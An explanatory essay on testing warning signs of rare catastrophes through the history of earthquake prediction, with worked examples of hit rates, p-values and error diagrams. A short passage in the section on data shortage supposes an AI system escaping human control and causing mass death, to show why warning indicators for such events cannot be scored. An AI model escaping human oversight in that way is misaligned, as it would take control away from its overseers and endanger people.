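# Testing warning signs of rare catastrophes in advance: lessons from earthquake prediction for AI warning indicators

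## What makes a claimed warning sign testable?

An earthquake precursor is an observable change said to make a large earthquake more likely soon afterwards. Reported precursors include falling well water, radon gas in the soil, electrical signals in the ground and restless animals. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, Italy, in April 2009, Italy's civil protection department appointed geoscientists from nine countries to review what was known about earthquake prediction. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) concluded that the search for precursors had not yet produced a successful short-term prediction scheme. Seismologists have developed a stricter way to test such claims, in which they write down a prediction, wait for new earthquakes, and then score it. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises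 a similar need. Researchers want warning indicators, meaning measurements of an AI system or its use that should signal rising danger, but some of the catastrophes these indicators are meant to warn of have never happened.

### From a story to a prediction

A farmer who says "The well level fell before the earthquake" may be right, but nobody can test her claim. A testable version would state how far the water must drop, how long the warning then lasts, how large an earthquake must be to count, and how close to the well it must strike. Most importantly, testing it requires knowing how often the level fell just as far with no earthquake afterward. That record is very hard to reconstruct in hindsight, because an earthquake is what makes people think back to their wells.

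A real case of this kind comes from south-west Japan, where the magnitude 8.1 Nankai earthquake struck on 21 December 1946. Ando, drawing on a survey meant to inspect damaged hydrographic facilities, reports that groundwater had dropped at 16 sites along 400 km of coast about a week earlier. Koizumi counts 12 wells, dates the drop to a few days before the earthquake, and notes that nobody measured the levels, so the figure of a metre or more is inferred. Umeda and Itaba (2016) count 24 places where witnesses saw abnormal changes in wells or in the sea. They also used recent measurements from three of the wells to check whether such drops occur at other times. Without that comparison, even consistent reports from 24 places cannot show that a falling well level is a warning sign of an earthquake.

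*Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, Jackson's paper for a 1995 colloquium, gives an example of a complete prediction: an earthquake of moment magnitude 6.0 or more will occur during 1996, less than 20 km deep, between latitudes 32.5 and 40 degrees north and longitudes 114 and 125 degrees west. The example also specifies the earthquake lists that will be used to determine the magnitude and location, the date on which to consult them, and the time zone.

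A prediction should specify how its outcome will be measured, because the choice of measure can decide whether it succeeds. Seismologists first gave the L'Aquila earthquake a local magnitude of 5.8 and later revised it to 5.9, while its moment magnitude was 6.3. A prediction of "magnitude 6 or more" would have failed on the local scale and succeeded on the moment scale. Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts*, require the predictor to name an authoritative, independent data source in advance. Different networks can assign different magnitudes to the same earthquake, and someone who chooses the source afterwards can choose the one that fits the prediction.

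One way to make the farmer's claim testable is to define the alarm and the target event. An alarm is a statement that a target event is expected within a stated region and period. Here, an alarm begins whenever the water level in the well falls by more than 20 cm in a week, and it lasts for the following week. The target event is an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more within 50 km of the well, as listed by the national seismological service.

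### Four outcomes

Each week now has one of four outcomes. The invented figures below cover 1,000 weeks (about 19 years), ten of which had a target event. They compare the repaired rule with a looser one that counts any fall, and with two rules that ignore the well.

| Outcome | Any fall | Fall of more than 20 cm | Alarm every week | No alarm ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit (alarm, earthquake) | 7 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
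| Miss (no alarm, earthquake) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| False alarm (alarm, no earthquake) | 493 | 46 | 990 | 0 |
| Correct silence (no alarm, no earthquake) | 497 | 944 | 0 | 990 |

The well level fell before seven of the last ten earthquakes, but it falls in about half of all weeks, so random alarms covering the same number of weeks would catch five of the ten on average. The permanent alarm catches all ten but provides no information. The 20 cm rule has the lowest hit rate of the three rules that ever sound an alarm, but it is by far the most interesting because it caught four earthquakes while covering only 5% of the weeks. Random alarms covering that many weeks would catch an average of 0.5.

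A p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the sign carried no information. A small p-value makes luck a poor explanation, but it does not give the probability that the claim is true. The p-value is about 0.17 for the looser rule, so luck remains a plausible explanation there, and about 0.001 for the 20 cm rule.

The share of weeks that a rule gets right is an equally bad way to judge it. The 20 cm rule is correct in 948 weeks out of 1,000, but the rule that never sounds an alarm is correct in 990, because the target event is rare. Seismologists therefore look at misses and alarm time together, which the error diagram plots against each other.

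An alarm can also cover too large an area or set its magnitude threshold too low. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting gives the example of predicting an earthquake above magnitude 4 somewhere in Italy within the next year. This prediction is almost certain to come true, so it is reliable in the Commission's terms. But it has no skill, because anyone with a record of past Italian earthquakes could have made it.

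Even a rule with real skill may have little practical use. Of the 50 alarms under the 20 cm rule, 46 were false, and a district that evacuated each time would soon stop doing so. Studies of actual precursors often did not count false alarms. The Commission found that only about 10% of observed radon anomalies came before an earthquake, and that systematic studies of false alarms and missed earthquakes were rare.

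### How earthquakes occur

Whether four hits in ten is surprising depends on when and where earthquakes usually happen. Seismologists estimate this from an earthquake catalogue, which lists each earthquake's time, depth, magnitude and epicentre (the point on the surface above where it began). Magnitude measures an earthquake's size at its source on a logarithmic scale, whereas shaking varies from place to place. Seismologists infer these entries from recordings of seismic waves. Every catalogue misses earthquakes below a certain magnitude, which was about 1.5 around L'Aquila in 2009. This limit rises for a while after a large earthquake because its waves hide those of smaller ones.

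The frequencies of small and large earthquakes follow a remarkably steady pattern, the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a given region and period, a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. When b = 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit increase in magnitude, so an active fault system produces about 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6. The law must break down at some magnitude because the size of a fault system limits the size of its earthquakes, but that magnitude is difficult to estimate.

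For the timing of earthquakes, the simplest model is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. Under this model a long quiet spell does not make an earthquake "due". If the average rate is r per year, the probability of at least one event in t years is

p₀ = 1 − e^(−rt)

Jackson applied the formula to his own example. Earthquakes that satisfy the prediction occur about 1.5 times a year, because the area covers all of California, so it had a 78% chance of coming true by luck. He made the same calculation for Parkfield, a stretch of the San Andreas fault where seismologists had put the probability of an earthquake before 1993 at 95%. Such earthquakes occurred there every 22 years on average, so the chance of one in a ten-year window was about 37%. The earthquake did not happen until 2004, but even if it had happened within the predicted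 period, it would have been weak evidence for the theory behind the prediction.

Real earthquakes come in clusters, so they are not independent of one another. A large earthquake sets off aftershocks, and their rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since it struck, so the rate after ten days is about a tenth of the rate after one day. Seismologists can only tell in hindsight whether an earthquake was a foreshock, a mainshock or an aftershock. In 2016 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in Kumamoto, Japan, was taken for a mainshock until a magnitude 7.3 earthquake followed 28 hours later, and the first was then relabeled a foreshock. Mizrahi and colleagues cite a count in which more than 10% of the world's earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more between 1980 and 2019 were followed by a larger one within 60 days and 100 km.

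Clustering can invalidate the farmer's p-value. Suppose the four hits all fell within two months, as aftershocks of a single larger earthquake. The figure of 0.001 is based on four separate coincidences, but there may have been only one. Shaking is also known to change the water level in wells, so the first earthquake might have both lowered the water and triggered the aftershocks. The well would then appear to predict events that any seismologist already expected. A fair test has to compare the sign with a model that includes clustering, such as ETAS, in which every earthquake can trigger others.

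### Predictions, forecasts and when to test them

The well rule is a prediction in the strict sense because its alarm is either on or off in a given week. A forecast instead gives the probability of the target event. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting describes a case in which an area has a 0.01% chance of a target earthquake based on the long-term record, and a burst of small earthquakes raises it to 1%. That is a hundredfold increase, but the earthquake will still almost certainly not happen. Short-term forecast probabilities for large earthquakes are typically below 1% per day, even when they have risen steeply.

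A forecast can be converted into alarms by choosing a probability threshold, say 0.5%, and sounding the alarm above it. This loses information, since 0.6% and 6% trigger the same alarm. It also mixes two questions that Jackson wanted to keep separate, whether the scientific hypothesis is any good and how the authorities should respond to it. The drawback of a forecast is that no single day can refute it. A tester has to collect many days with a stated probability of 1% and check whether an earthquake occurred on about one in a hundred of them.

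For both kinds of statement, the value of a test depends heavily on what the person who built the method knew at the time. Suppose the farmer's neighbour, a statistician, went through all 1,000 weeks and chose 20 cm because it gave the best score. A score from those same weeks is the result of a retrospective test. It overstates how good the rule is, and may reflect the neighbour's search more than the well's behaviour. Mizrahi and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a method's retrospective performance is an upper bound on its performance on future earthquakes. *Earthquake forecasting* (2013), a mathematical treatment of how to score precursors, likewise allows the retrospective score only for a preliminary selection among them.

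The neighbour could instead choose the threshold using the first 700 weeks and score it on the remaining 300. This is a pseudo-prospective test, in which the scoring data come later than the fitting data but the outcome is already known. It is a real improvement, but a neighbour who remembers a damaging earthquake in week 850 may choose the well, the distance or the minimum magnitude with that earthquake in mind, perhaps without noticing. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) warns of this kind of indirect influence. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) therefore treats such tests as preparation for prospective ones, or a complement to them.

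In a prospective test, the forecaster fixes the method, the target and the score before the data exist, so knowledge of the outcomes cannot influence those choices. The forecasts can be computed later, provided that the procedure is fully automatic and the model has no access to anything after the forecast date. Mizrahi and colleagues observe that most published evaluations are retrospective because prospective tests require waiting for new data.

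### The shortage of data

The larger the target event, the longer it takes to test a warning sign. The imaginary district had ten earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in 19 years. For the same district, the Gutenberg–Richter law predicts one of magnitude 6 or more in 19 years and one of magnitude 7 or more in about 190 years. A test with ten earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more would therefore take about 1,900 years. Real instrumental catalogues reach back about a century, while the more active faults in the region around L'Aquila produce a large earthquake every 500 to 2,000 years. Warning signs are thus hardest to test for the earthquakes that kill the most people, and a sign that works for magnitude 5 may not work for magnitude 7.

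Some of the AI events that people fear most, such as an AI system escaping human control and causing mass death, have never happened. Every rule therefore has zero hits and zero misses in the table, so its hit rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A rule that never sounds an alarm has a perfect record, and every alarm that expires counts as false, however sound the reasoning behind it. Seismologists who lack large earthquakes can study small ones, using a well-tested law that relates the numbers of the two. No one knows whether minor AI incidents have a similarly steady relation to catastrophic ones.

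## Why did precursors found in past records fail to predict?

In the early 1970s many seismologists believed that practical earthquake prediction was only a few years away, but by the 1990s many doubted that it was possible. Researchers had found most of the precursors behind the early optimism by searching records after an earthquake, and the same signals did not appear reliably before later earthquakes.

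### Dilatancy, Haicheng and Tangshan

The optimism had a physical basis. When researchers squeeze crystalline rock almost to breaking point in a laboratory, small cracks open and the rock swells, an effect called dilatancy. The cracks slow pressure waves more than shear waves, so the ratio of the two speeds, Vp/Vs, falls. According to the dilatancy–diffusion hypothesis, the same thing happens around a fault before an earthquake. Groundwater would then seep into the cracks, the ratio would recover, and the water pressure would weaken the fault until it slipped. Dilatancy also seemed to explain reports of land rising and of changes in the ground's electrical resistivity, so a single mechanism could account for several precursors.

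Early results were encouraging. Russian seismologists reported a change in Vp/Vs in a region where an earthquake later struck. American researchers used the ratio to predict an earthquake at Blue Mountain Lake, New York, in 1973, and the method was also credited with predicting one near Riverside, California, in 1974. Both predictions were informal, but some scientists took them as confirmation and wrote that prediction was "on the verge of practical reality".

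The dilatancy hypothesis did badly in later tests. A 1976 prediction, based on the same ratio, was for an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6.5 near Los Angeles, which did not occur. Researchers who timed waves from quarry blasts, which give more precise and repeatable measurements than earthquakes, found no such changes in speed. A reanalysis of two Californian earthquakes concluded that the reported changes probably had other causes, including the selection of data after the event. Reports of large velocity changes had stopped by about 1980. The laboratory evidence for dilatancy was solid, but nobody had shown that a fault many kilometres long behaves like a small rock sample.

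China's apparent prediction of an earthquake in 1975 was less successful than early accounts suggested. The magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Haicheng, in the north-east, on 4 February. The authorities had issued a medium-term prediction the previous June, and early accounts credited them with evacuating people in time and reported fewer than 300 deaths in an area of about 1.6 million people. In 2006, researchers who had gained access to many of the original records estimated 2,041 deaths. They found no official short-term prediction, although individual scientists had made one. Foreshocks alone, including one of magnitude 4.7 the day before, had prompted the final decisions to warn and evacuate. The timing was also lucky, because the earthquake came at 19:36, when most people were neither at work nor asleep.

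Reacting to the foreshocks saved lives at Haicheng, but foreshocks are not a reliable warning sign. In southern California, only about 6% of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more are followed by a larger one within five days and 10 km. Many large earthquakes have no obvious foreshocks. In July 1976, less than 18 months after Haicheng, an earthquake destroyed the city of Tangshan, about 400 km away, and killed more than 240,000 people by the official count. No comparable foreshocks came before it, and the city received no official warning. The government reportedly purged members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences afterwards for ignoring scientific predictions of the earthquake. Such predictions may well have existed, because when many people are predicting earthquakes, someone can usually claim to have predicted the one that occurs.

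### Forty nominations

Scientists published around 400 reports of possible precursors, of roughly twenty types. In the early 1990s the International Association of Seismology and Physics of the Earth's Interior tried to separate the stronger cases from the weaker ones by inviting nominations for a list of significant precursors. It asked nominators to show a plausible link to stress or strain in the crust, and a signal on more than one instrument or at more than one site. The signal's strength had to be plausible given its distance from the earthquake. Nominators also had to discuss how much of the monitored area and time would be classed as dangerous under their method.

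Researchers nominated 40 precursors, and the association accepted five, including foreshocks, as possibly significant. Two of the five rested on a single observation each, so the list was mostly a guide to what deserved more study. Acceptance did not mean that anyone could use a precursor to issue warnings.

### Parkfield

The Parkfield forecast, whose chance of success Jackson calculated, avoided one weakness of these reports because seismologists made it years before the earthquake. Moderate earthquakes had struck Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The last two gaps were 12 and 32 years, but in 1985 the seismologists Bakun and Lindh noted that the sequence looks much more regular without the 1934 earthquake. They added 22 years to 1966 and expected the next earthquake around 1988, and almost certainly before 1993. The council that evaluates earthquake predictions for the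 United States government agreed.

The United States Geological Survey and the State of California then built one of the densest monitoring networks in the world at Parkfield, partly to detect any precursor. The prediction window closed in 1993 without the expected earthquake. A magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck on 28 September 2004, 38 years after the previous one, and the instruments recorded no obvious precursor. The Survey also searched the records for electromagnetic signals and found none.

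Parkfield is unusually informative for a failed forecast. Bakun and Lindh had published the forecast window in advance, so nobody could count the 2004 earthquake as a success. But they based the forecast on only five gaps between earthquakes, which looked regular partly because they set one earthquake aside. Sensitive instruments were already running close to the fault, so the lack of a precursor is stronger evidence here than it would be elsewhere. It counts strongly against the idea that a large, easily measured precursor comes before every magnitude 6 earthquake. Weaker signals, or signals that occur only before much larger earthquakes, remain possible.

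### The VAN dispute

The longest argument over a precursor concerns electrical signals in Greece. In 1981 three physicists at the University of Athens, Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, claimed that they could predict earthquakes from brief changes in the natural voltage between electrodes buried in the ground, a method named VAN after their initials. In 1984 they claimed that a signal preceded every sizeable earthquake by 6 to 115 hours, and that no signal occurred without an earthquake following it. They said they had predicted 18 of 23 earthquakes between January and September 1983. The group later claimed to predict earthquakes above magnitude 5 from several hours to a few weeks ahead, to within 0.7 magnitude units and 100 km.

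Critics objected most to how the group counted successes. In some telegrams, the group gave no time limit and predicted either of two earthquakes, such as one of magnitude 5.3 300 km north-west of Athens or one of magnitude 5.8 240 km to the west. With an allowance of 0.7 magnitude units, a prediction of magnitude 6.0 also covers magnitude 5.3, and by the Gutenberg–Richter law earthquakes above 5.3 are about five times as common as those above 6.0. The group issued 94 predictions between January 1987 and June 1995. It listed 14 earthquakes that it should have predicted and claimed ten successes, but reviewers who applied its stated limits found one.

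The list of earthquakes was also in dispute. The seismologist Max Wyss checked one of the group's claims against the official Greek bulletin, which the group had given as its source. He reported that 37% of the earthquakes in the bulletin, including the largest, were missing from the group's list, and that 40% of the earthquakes on the list were not in the bulletin. Mulargia and Gasperini found that the predictions matched earthquakes that had already happened much better than those that followed, which suggests comparing the predictions with alarms issued automatically after each earthquake.

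The group replied that Wyss had misunderstood its work, and that his way of calculating chance would give probabilities above 1 for a perfect method. An independent evaluation also supported the group, finding that it had predicted six of the 12 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more and that half of its predictions had succeeded. After allowing for the high seismicity of the areas covered by the predictions, the evaluator rejected chance as an explanation at a confidence level of 99.8%. Critics answered that such calculations ignore the clustering of earthquakes in time.

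Researchers also disagreed about where the signals came from. One group of critics matched a signal to digital radio transmissions from a military base. The VAN group said its criteria already separated such noise from real signals, but the same critics later found man-made signals that passed those criteria. In 2003 supporters of the method proposed a statistical way to tell real signals from man-made ones, based on how strongly a signal correlates with itself over long periods. This test might show that the signals come from a distinct source, but it would not show whether they predict anything.

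The group says it has posted all its alarms publicly since 2006. It posted one on 1 February 2008, two weeks before a magnitude 6.9 earthquake, the strongest in Greece between 1983 and 2011. The seismologist Gerassimos Papadopoulos called the group's reports confusing and ambiguous, and the group insisted in the same journal issue that the prediction was accurate. In 2011 the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting concluded that the claimed predictive ability could not be confirmed. A 2020 review found too many false alarms for the method to be usable, and the group replied that the reviewers had misunderstood the method. Posting alarms in advance is an improvement, but it cannot settle the dispute while the two sides interpret the same alarm differently.

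### How hindsight produces precursors

A worthless signal can look like a precursor without any dishonesty, often because researchers decide after the earthquake how far apart in time and space the two may be. Suppose a region averages one earthquake of the relevant size per month, at random times. A researcher who allows a week between signal and earthquake will find a match for 21% of randomly chosen dates, and one who allows three months will find a match for 95%. These limits can become very loose. In the radon studies that the Commission reviewed, researchers had linked changes in the gas to earthquakes as far as 1,000 km away and months later.

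The same freedom affects predictions made before an earthquake. After California's Loma Prieta earthquake in October 1989, the seismologist Ruth Harris reviewed 18 papers containing 26 forecasts that people had connected with it. None was specific enough for a rigorous test. One research group had issued several overlapping versions of its forecast, including one that expired in July 1989 and another that ran into 1990, so it could claim success whether the earthquake came before or after July.

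Loma Prieta also produced one of the most famous precursors, but there were few records from quiet periods to compare it with. A magnetometer at Corralitos, 7 km from the epicentre, recorded unusual magnetic activity for a month before the earthquake. Three hours before it, the readings rose to about 30 times their normal level. The instrument had shown nothing like it before, but it had been running for only two years. Researchers installed more magnetometers across California and did not see the signal again over the next ten years, despite several large earthquakes. Later studies attributed the readings to an unrelated magnetic disturbance or a faulty sensor. The lack of quiet-period records is worse for reports of strange animal behaviour. A 2018 review covering more than 130 species found that the vast majority of studies did not record how often the animals behaved oddly when no earthquake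 followed.

Researchers also search many signals, or many versions of one signal. *Assessment of a claimed ultra-low frequency electromagnetic (ULFEM) earthquake precursor* examined magnetic pulses that others had linked to an earthquake in California. The result depended on how strong and how long a pulse had to be to count, and no physical theory set those thresholds. The pulses did not become more frequent before another earthquake, at Alum Rock in 2010. They were most common when people are most active, so they probably came from nearby machinery or other human activity.

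Agreement between instruments does not protect against such errors when the instruments share a source of noise. *On the reported ionospheric precursor of the 1999 Hector Mine, California earthquake* (2012) describes how one team used GPS data from sites near the epicentre to identify unusual changes in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, starting a week before the earthquake. Another team had already attributed the changes near the epicentre to solar and geomagnetic activity. A solar disturbance affects every receiver in the region, so more receivers would not have helped to show whether the changes were a precursor or an effect of this activity. A 2017 analysis of earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more found a worldwide link with ionospheric disturbances, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the effects of solar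 weather.

Finally, failures often go unreported. A researcher who finds no signal before an earthquake usually has nothing to publish. The public record of predictions has the same bias. In 1999 a report on China counted more than 30 unofficial earthquake warnings in three years. None was accurate, and few people outside the affected cities would remember them. Brian Brady, a physicist at the United States Bureau of Mines, revised the date of a predicted earthquake off Peru several times around 1980. An official at the Geological Survey complained that if Brady could go on like this, "he will eventually get a hit". Brady withdrew the prediction in July 1981, after the first date had passed without the predicted earthquake. His failures are well known only because newspapers in Lima had put the prediction on their front pages.

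### Testing 210 rules

The effect of searching many rules is easy to calculate. At the 5% level, a worthless rule passes the test one time in twenty. A researcher who tries 210 worthless rules, each independent of the others, should therefore expect

210 × 0.05 = 10.5

apparent successes. The probability that none of them passes is 0.95²¹⁰, or about 1 in 50,000. If the researcher publishes only the best rule, readers will see an impressive p-value and know nothing of the other 209. One standard correction divides the threshold by the number of rules, which lowers it here from 0.05 to about 0.00024.

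Seismologists tested exactly this many rules in a trial covering the Kurile–Japan subduction zone, where the Pacific plate sinks beneath its neighbours. They studied seismic quiescence, an unusually long period with few or no moderate earthquakes. Researchers had discussed quiescence as a precursor for half a century, mostly by finding more large earthquakes that had followed a quiet period. For the trial, seismologists instead examined the whole region from 1988 to 2014, including the times and places where no large earthquake followed.

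Each rule sounded an alarm when no earthquake of magnitude 5 or more had occurred around a location for a minimum number of years. The seismologists tried seven minimums from 7 to 13 years, six alarm radii from 50 to 100 km, and five alarm durations from 4 to 8 years, which gives 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 combinations. The targets were eight earthquakes of magnitude at least 7.5 and below 8.5. The seismologists left out the magnitude 9.1 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 because the quiet period before it had lasted more than 20 years, and their method could not detect quiet periods of 15 years or more. The reason is sensible, but they made the choice knowing the outcome, and the earthquake would otherwise have counted as a miss.

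With all eight earthquakes in the sample, 15 rules had p-values below 5%. Ten of them required nine quiet years and predicted seven or eight of the earthquakes, but their alarms covered 50 to 70% of the monitored space and time. The other five predicted five or six earthquakes, with alarms covering 27 to 39%. Overall, the 15 rules did about twice as well as random alarms of the same extent.

Fifteen rules passed, more than the 10.5 expected by chance, but the comparison is misleading because the 210 rules are not independent. A rule that requires 11 quiet years and one that requires 12 produce many of the same alarms, so one coincidence can make several rules pass. The corrected threshold of 0.00024 is probably too strict for the same reason, but none of the 15 rules has a p-value close to it. Even a rule that caught all eight earthquakes with alarms covering half of the space and time would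 have a p-value of 0.5⁸, or about 0.004.

The seismologists then split the record in two, with four earthquakes in each part. When they chose rules using the years before 1995, nine passed the 5% level, and many caught more than three times as many earthquakes as random alarms would have. The most selective rules, which required 12 quiet years, caught three of the four earthquakes. In the later period, most of these caught only one of the four, about as many as random alarms would have caught and sometimes fewer. The rules had been fitted to a coincidence in the early data, where three of the four earthquakes happened to follow very long quiet periods. Only one of the later four did.

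Less selective rules did better, catching at least three of the four earthquakes in both periods, although their advantage over random alarms shrank. Rules chosen on the later years and tested on the earlier ones also performed similarly in both periods, with about twice the success of random alarms. But no rule reached the 5% significance level on the four later earthquakes, so this reversed test had formally failed before the evaluation began. The seismologists concluded that quiescence probably carries some information, and that 16 earthquakes, eight for each half, could be enough to show it. At the past rate of eight in 27 years, recording the eight more they need would take almost three decades.

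### A two-hour signal in GPS data

A more recent claim used a much larger set of earthquakes. In 2023 two French geophysicists reported in the journal *Science* that faults begin to slip slowly about two hours before large earthquakes. Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, set out the method again and answer their critics. They took 3,026 GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station they calculated how the ground would move if the fault started to slip at the point where the earthquake later began. They then compared this with the measured movement every five minutes and added up the results:

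S(t) = Σ u(t)·g / σ²

Here u(t) is the measured displacement at a station, g is the expected displacement and σ is the station's noise level. The product u(t)·g is positive when the ground has moved in the expected direction. Noise would hide a movement this small at any one station, but in a sum over thousands of records the noise should largely cancel and a real signal should build up. The sum rose during roughly the last two hours before the earthquakes.

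The noise cancels only if it differs from station to station. GPS stations in a region share some errors, for example from the atmosphere or from inaccurate satellite orbits, and these can make a whole network appear to drift together. Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, who write the blog Earthquake Insights, estimated this common-mode noise and subtracted it. Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* reported that the two-hour signal then disappeared, though Bradley and Hubbard's analysis had not been peer-reviewed. When they replaced the measurements with the common noise alone, they got a similar rise.

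Bletery and Nocquet confirm both findings, using the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations to estimate the common noise, but they dispute the implications. Slow slip on a fault also moves distant stations slightly, so subtracting their average movement could remove a real signal. When they added an artificial slip signal to real noise, this filter removed it. But they also report that the result depends heavily on which stretch of noise they use, and that filtering generally makes the artificial signal easier to see. The test therefore shows that the filter can hide a real signal, but not that it did so here.

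They also argue that noise would rarely produce such a rise at the right moment. They repeated the calculation for 100,000 sets of randomly chosen times. Only 0.3% ended with a rise as large relative to the preceding two days, and 0.03% with one that was both as large and as steady. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because both measures describe the shape of a curve the researchers had already seen.

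In another test, which addresses the criticism more directly, they shuffled the expected movements among the stations that had recorded the same earthquake. This should destroy a signal from the fault but leave one from common noise largely intact. In the correct arrangement, the final value was 1.79 times the highest value of the preceding two days. After shuffling, the typical ratio was still 1.23, which they accept may mean that much of the rise is common noise. A ratio as high as the real one appeared in 6.5% of the shuffles, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. However, the ratio was highest when they assumed the correct earthquake locations, and it stayed high only for slip directions within 30 degrees of the true one, which both favour a real signal.

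The result also depends heavily on a few well-recorded earthquakes. Three of the 90 account for 39% of the expected signal, and the rise becomes much weaker without them. Bletery and Nocquet have withdrawn a related claim that an oscillation before the Tohoku earthquake was a precursor, and now think it probably came from common noise. Bradley and Hubbard, who examined a new defence of the claim in July 2024, still described the data as noisy.

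Even if the signal is real, it cannot yet be used to predict earthquakes, as Bletery and Nocquet write on their web page, *precursory signal*. It appears only when data from many earthquakes are added together, and according to a commentary on PreventionWeb, slow slip of this kind may not be distinctly associated with large earthquakes. In their December 2024 reply, Bletery and Nocquet say their tests support a precursory phase but do not prove it. All the tests used GPS positions from a single laboratory in Nevada, and the geophysicists suggest that other groups process the raw data independently.

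## How does an error diagram score alarms?

Of the 210 quiescence rules, those with the most hits also had the most space and time under alarm, so counting hits was not enough to rank them. The error diagram accounts for both the hits and the space and time under alarm. Molchan proposed it in 1990, and many seismologists call it a Molchan diagram.

The vertical axis shows the miss rate ν, the share of target events that fall outside every alarm. The horizontal axis shows the alarm fraction τ, which for a single place is the share of time under alarm. The farmer's 20 cm rule missed six of ten earthquakes and raised alarms covering 50 of 1,000 weeks, so it is the point ν = 0.6, τ = 0.05.

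A forecaster who never sounds an alarm is in the top left corner of the diagram (ν = 1, τ = 0), and one who always has an alarm on is in the bottom right (ν = 0, τ = 1). Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008), in *Earthquake Prediction*, call these the optimistic and pessimistic strategies. The diagonal between the two corners, ν + τ = 1, represents random guessing. A forecaster who sounds the alarm in a random 30% of weeks catches about 30% of the earthquakes and misses the other 70%.

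Good rules lie below the diagonal, towards the bottom left corner, where a forecaster would miss nothing and need almost no alarm time. A rule above the diagonal does worse than guessing but still carries information, because a forecaster could swap the periods with and without an alarm and end up equally far below the diagonal.

### Tracing a curve

Each threshold for the well gives a different point on the diagram. The table adds a 10 cm rule to the rules already described, again with invented figures.

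| Alarm when the water falls by | Alarm weeks | Earthquakes caught | τ | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no alarm ever) | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1 |
| More than 20 cm | 50 | 4 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| More than 10 cm | 150 | 6 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Any amount | 500 | 7 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (alarm every week) | 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold adds alarm weeks without removing any, so each new point lies to the right of the last and never above it. The points trace a curve from the top left corner to the bottom right.

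A forecaster can also reach points between the rules by tossing a coin. If she follows the 20 cm rule on heads and the 10 cm rule on tails, in the long run she will have an alarm running 10% of the time and miss half of the earthquakes, which is the point halfway between the two rules. With a weighted coin, she can reach any point on the straight line between them. The set of attainable points is therefore convex, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its points.

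The rule that counts any fall catches fewer earthquakes than a partly random rule with the same number of alarms. A forecaster could sound the alarm after every fall of more than 10 cm and in a random 41% of the remaining weeks. Half of all weeks would still be under alarm, but she would catch 7.6 earthquakes on average instead of seven. The random alarms do better because earthquakes were less frequent in weeks with a fall of 10 cm or less (one in 350 weeks) than in weeks with steady or rising water (three in 500). With so few earthquakes, that difference may be luck, but on these figures the small falls do not justify an alarm.

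Molchan and Keilis-Borok use the name "error diagram" only for the lower edge of the attainable set, which shows the best possible long-run performance with a given kind of information. More information can lower this edge but cannot raise it, because a forecaster can ignore whatever doesn't help. A curve drawn from ten earthquakes is a rough estimate of this edge.

### Choosing a threshold

The best point on the curve depends on what misses and alarms cost. In Molchan's theory the average loss per week is

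L = αλν + βτ

Here λ is the average number of target events per week, α is the loss from each missed event, and β is the loss from keeping an alarm running for a week. Since λν is the average number of missed events per week, αλν is the weekly loss from misses, and βτ is the weekly loss from alarms.

The best strategy is to sound an alarm whenever r is greater than β/α, where r is the expected number of target events in the coming week, given everything the forecaster knows. For rare events, r is almost the same as the probability that one occurs. An alarm that week adds β to the loss and prevents αr of loss on average, so it lowers the expected loss only when r is above this threshold. Molchan and Keilis-Borok prove that no other use of the same information gives a lower long-run loss.

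In the farmer's district λ is 0.01, because ten earthquakes struck in 1,000 weeks. If a missed earthquake is as bad as 20 weeks of alarm, the threshold β/α is 5%. An earthquake followed 8% of the falls of more than 20 cm and 2% of the falls between 10 and 20 cm, so only the larger falls justify an alarm. If a missed earthquake is as bad as 100 weeks of alarm, the threshold drops to 1%, and the falls between 10 and 20 cm also justify an alarm. The total losses over 1,000 weeks, measured in weeks of alarm, confirm both conclusions.

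| Rule | Loss if a miss costs 20 weeks | Loss if a miss costs 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm ever | 200 | 1,000 |
| Fall of more than 20 cm | **170** | 650 |
| Fall of more than 10 cm | 230 | **550** |
| Any fall | 560 | 800 |
| Alarm every week | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On the diagram, all points with the same loss lie on a straight line with slope −β/(αλ). This slope is −5 for the lower cost of a miss and −1 for the higher one. A slope of −5 means an extra percentage point of alarm time is worthwhile only if it catches at least another five percentage points of the earthquakes. To find the best rule, a forecaster can start with a line of the right slope near the bottom left corner and move it outwards, keeping its slope the same, until it touches the curve. The line with slope −5 touches at the 20 cm rule, and the line with slope −1 touches at the 10 cm rule.

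In principle this separates science from policy, as Jackson wanted, since seismologists estimate r and the people who bear the consequences choose the threshold. Molchan and Keilis-Borok doubt that this works well in practice, because large earthquakes are so rare that they hardly affect how well a statistical model fits a catalogue. A model can fit well by describing ordinary clusters and aftershocks while missing whatever comes before a large earthquake. Their example is ETAS, whose estimated rate rises when small earthquakes become more frequent but is low in quiet areas, so a threshold on that rate would never produce an alarm for seismic quiescence. If a model of this kind ends up close to the diagonal, that is poor evidence that nobody can predict large earthquakes.

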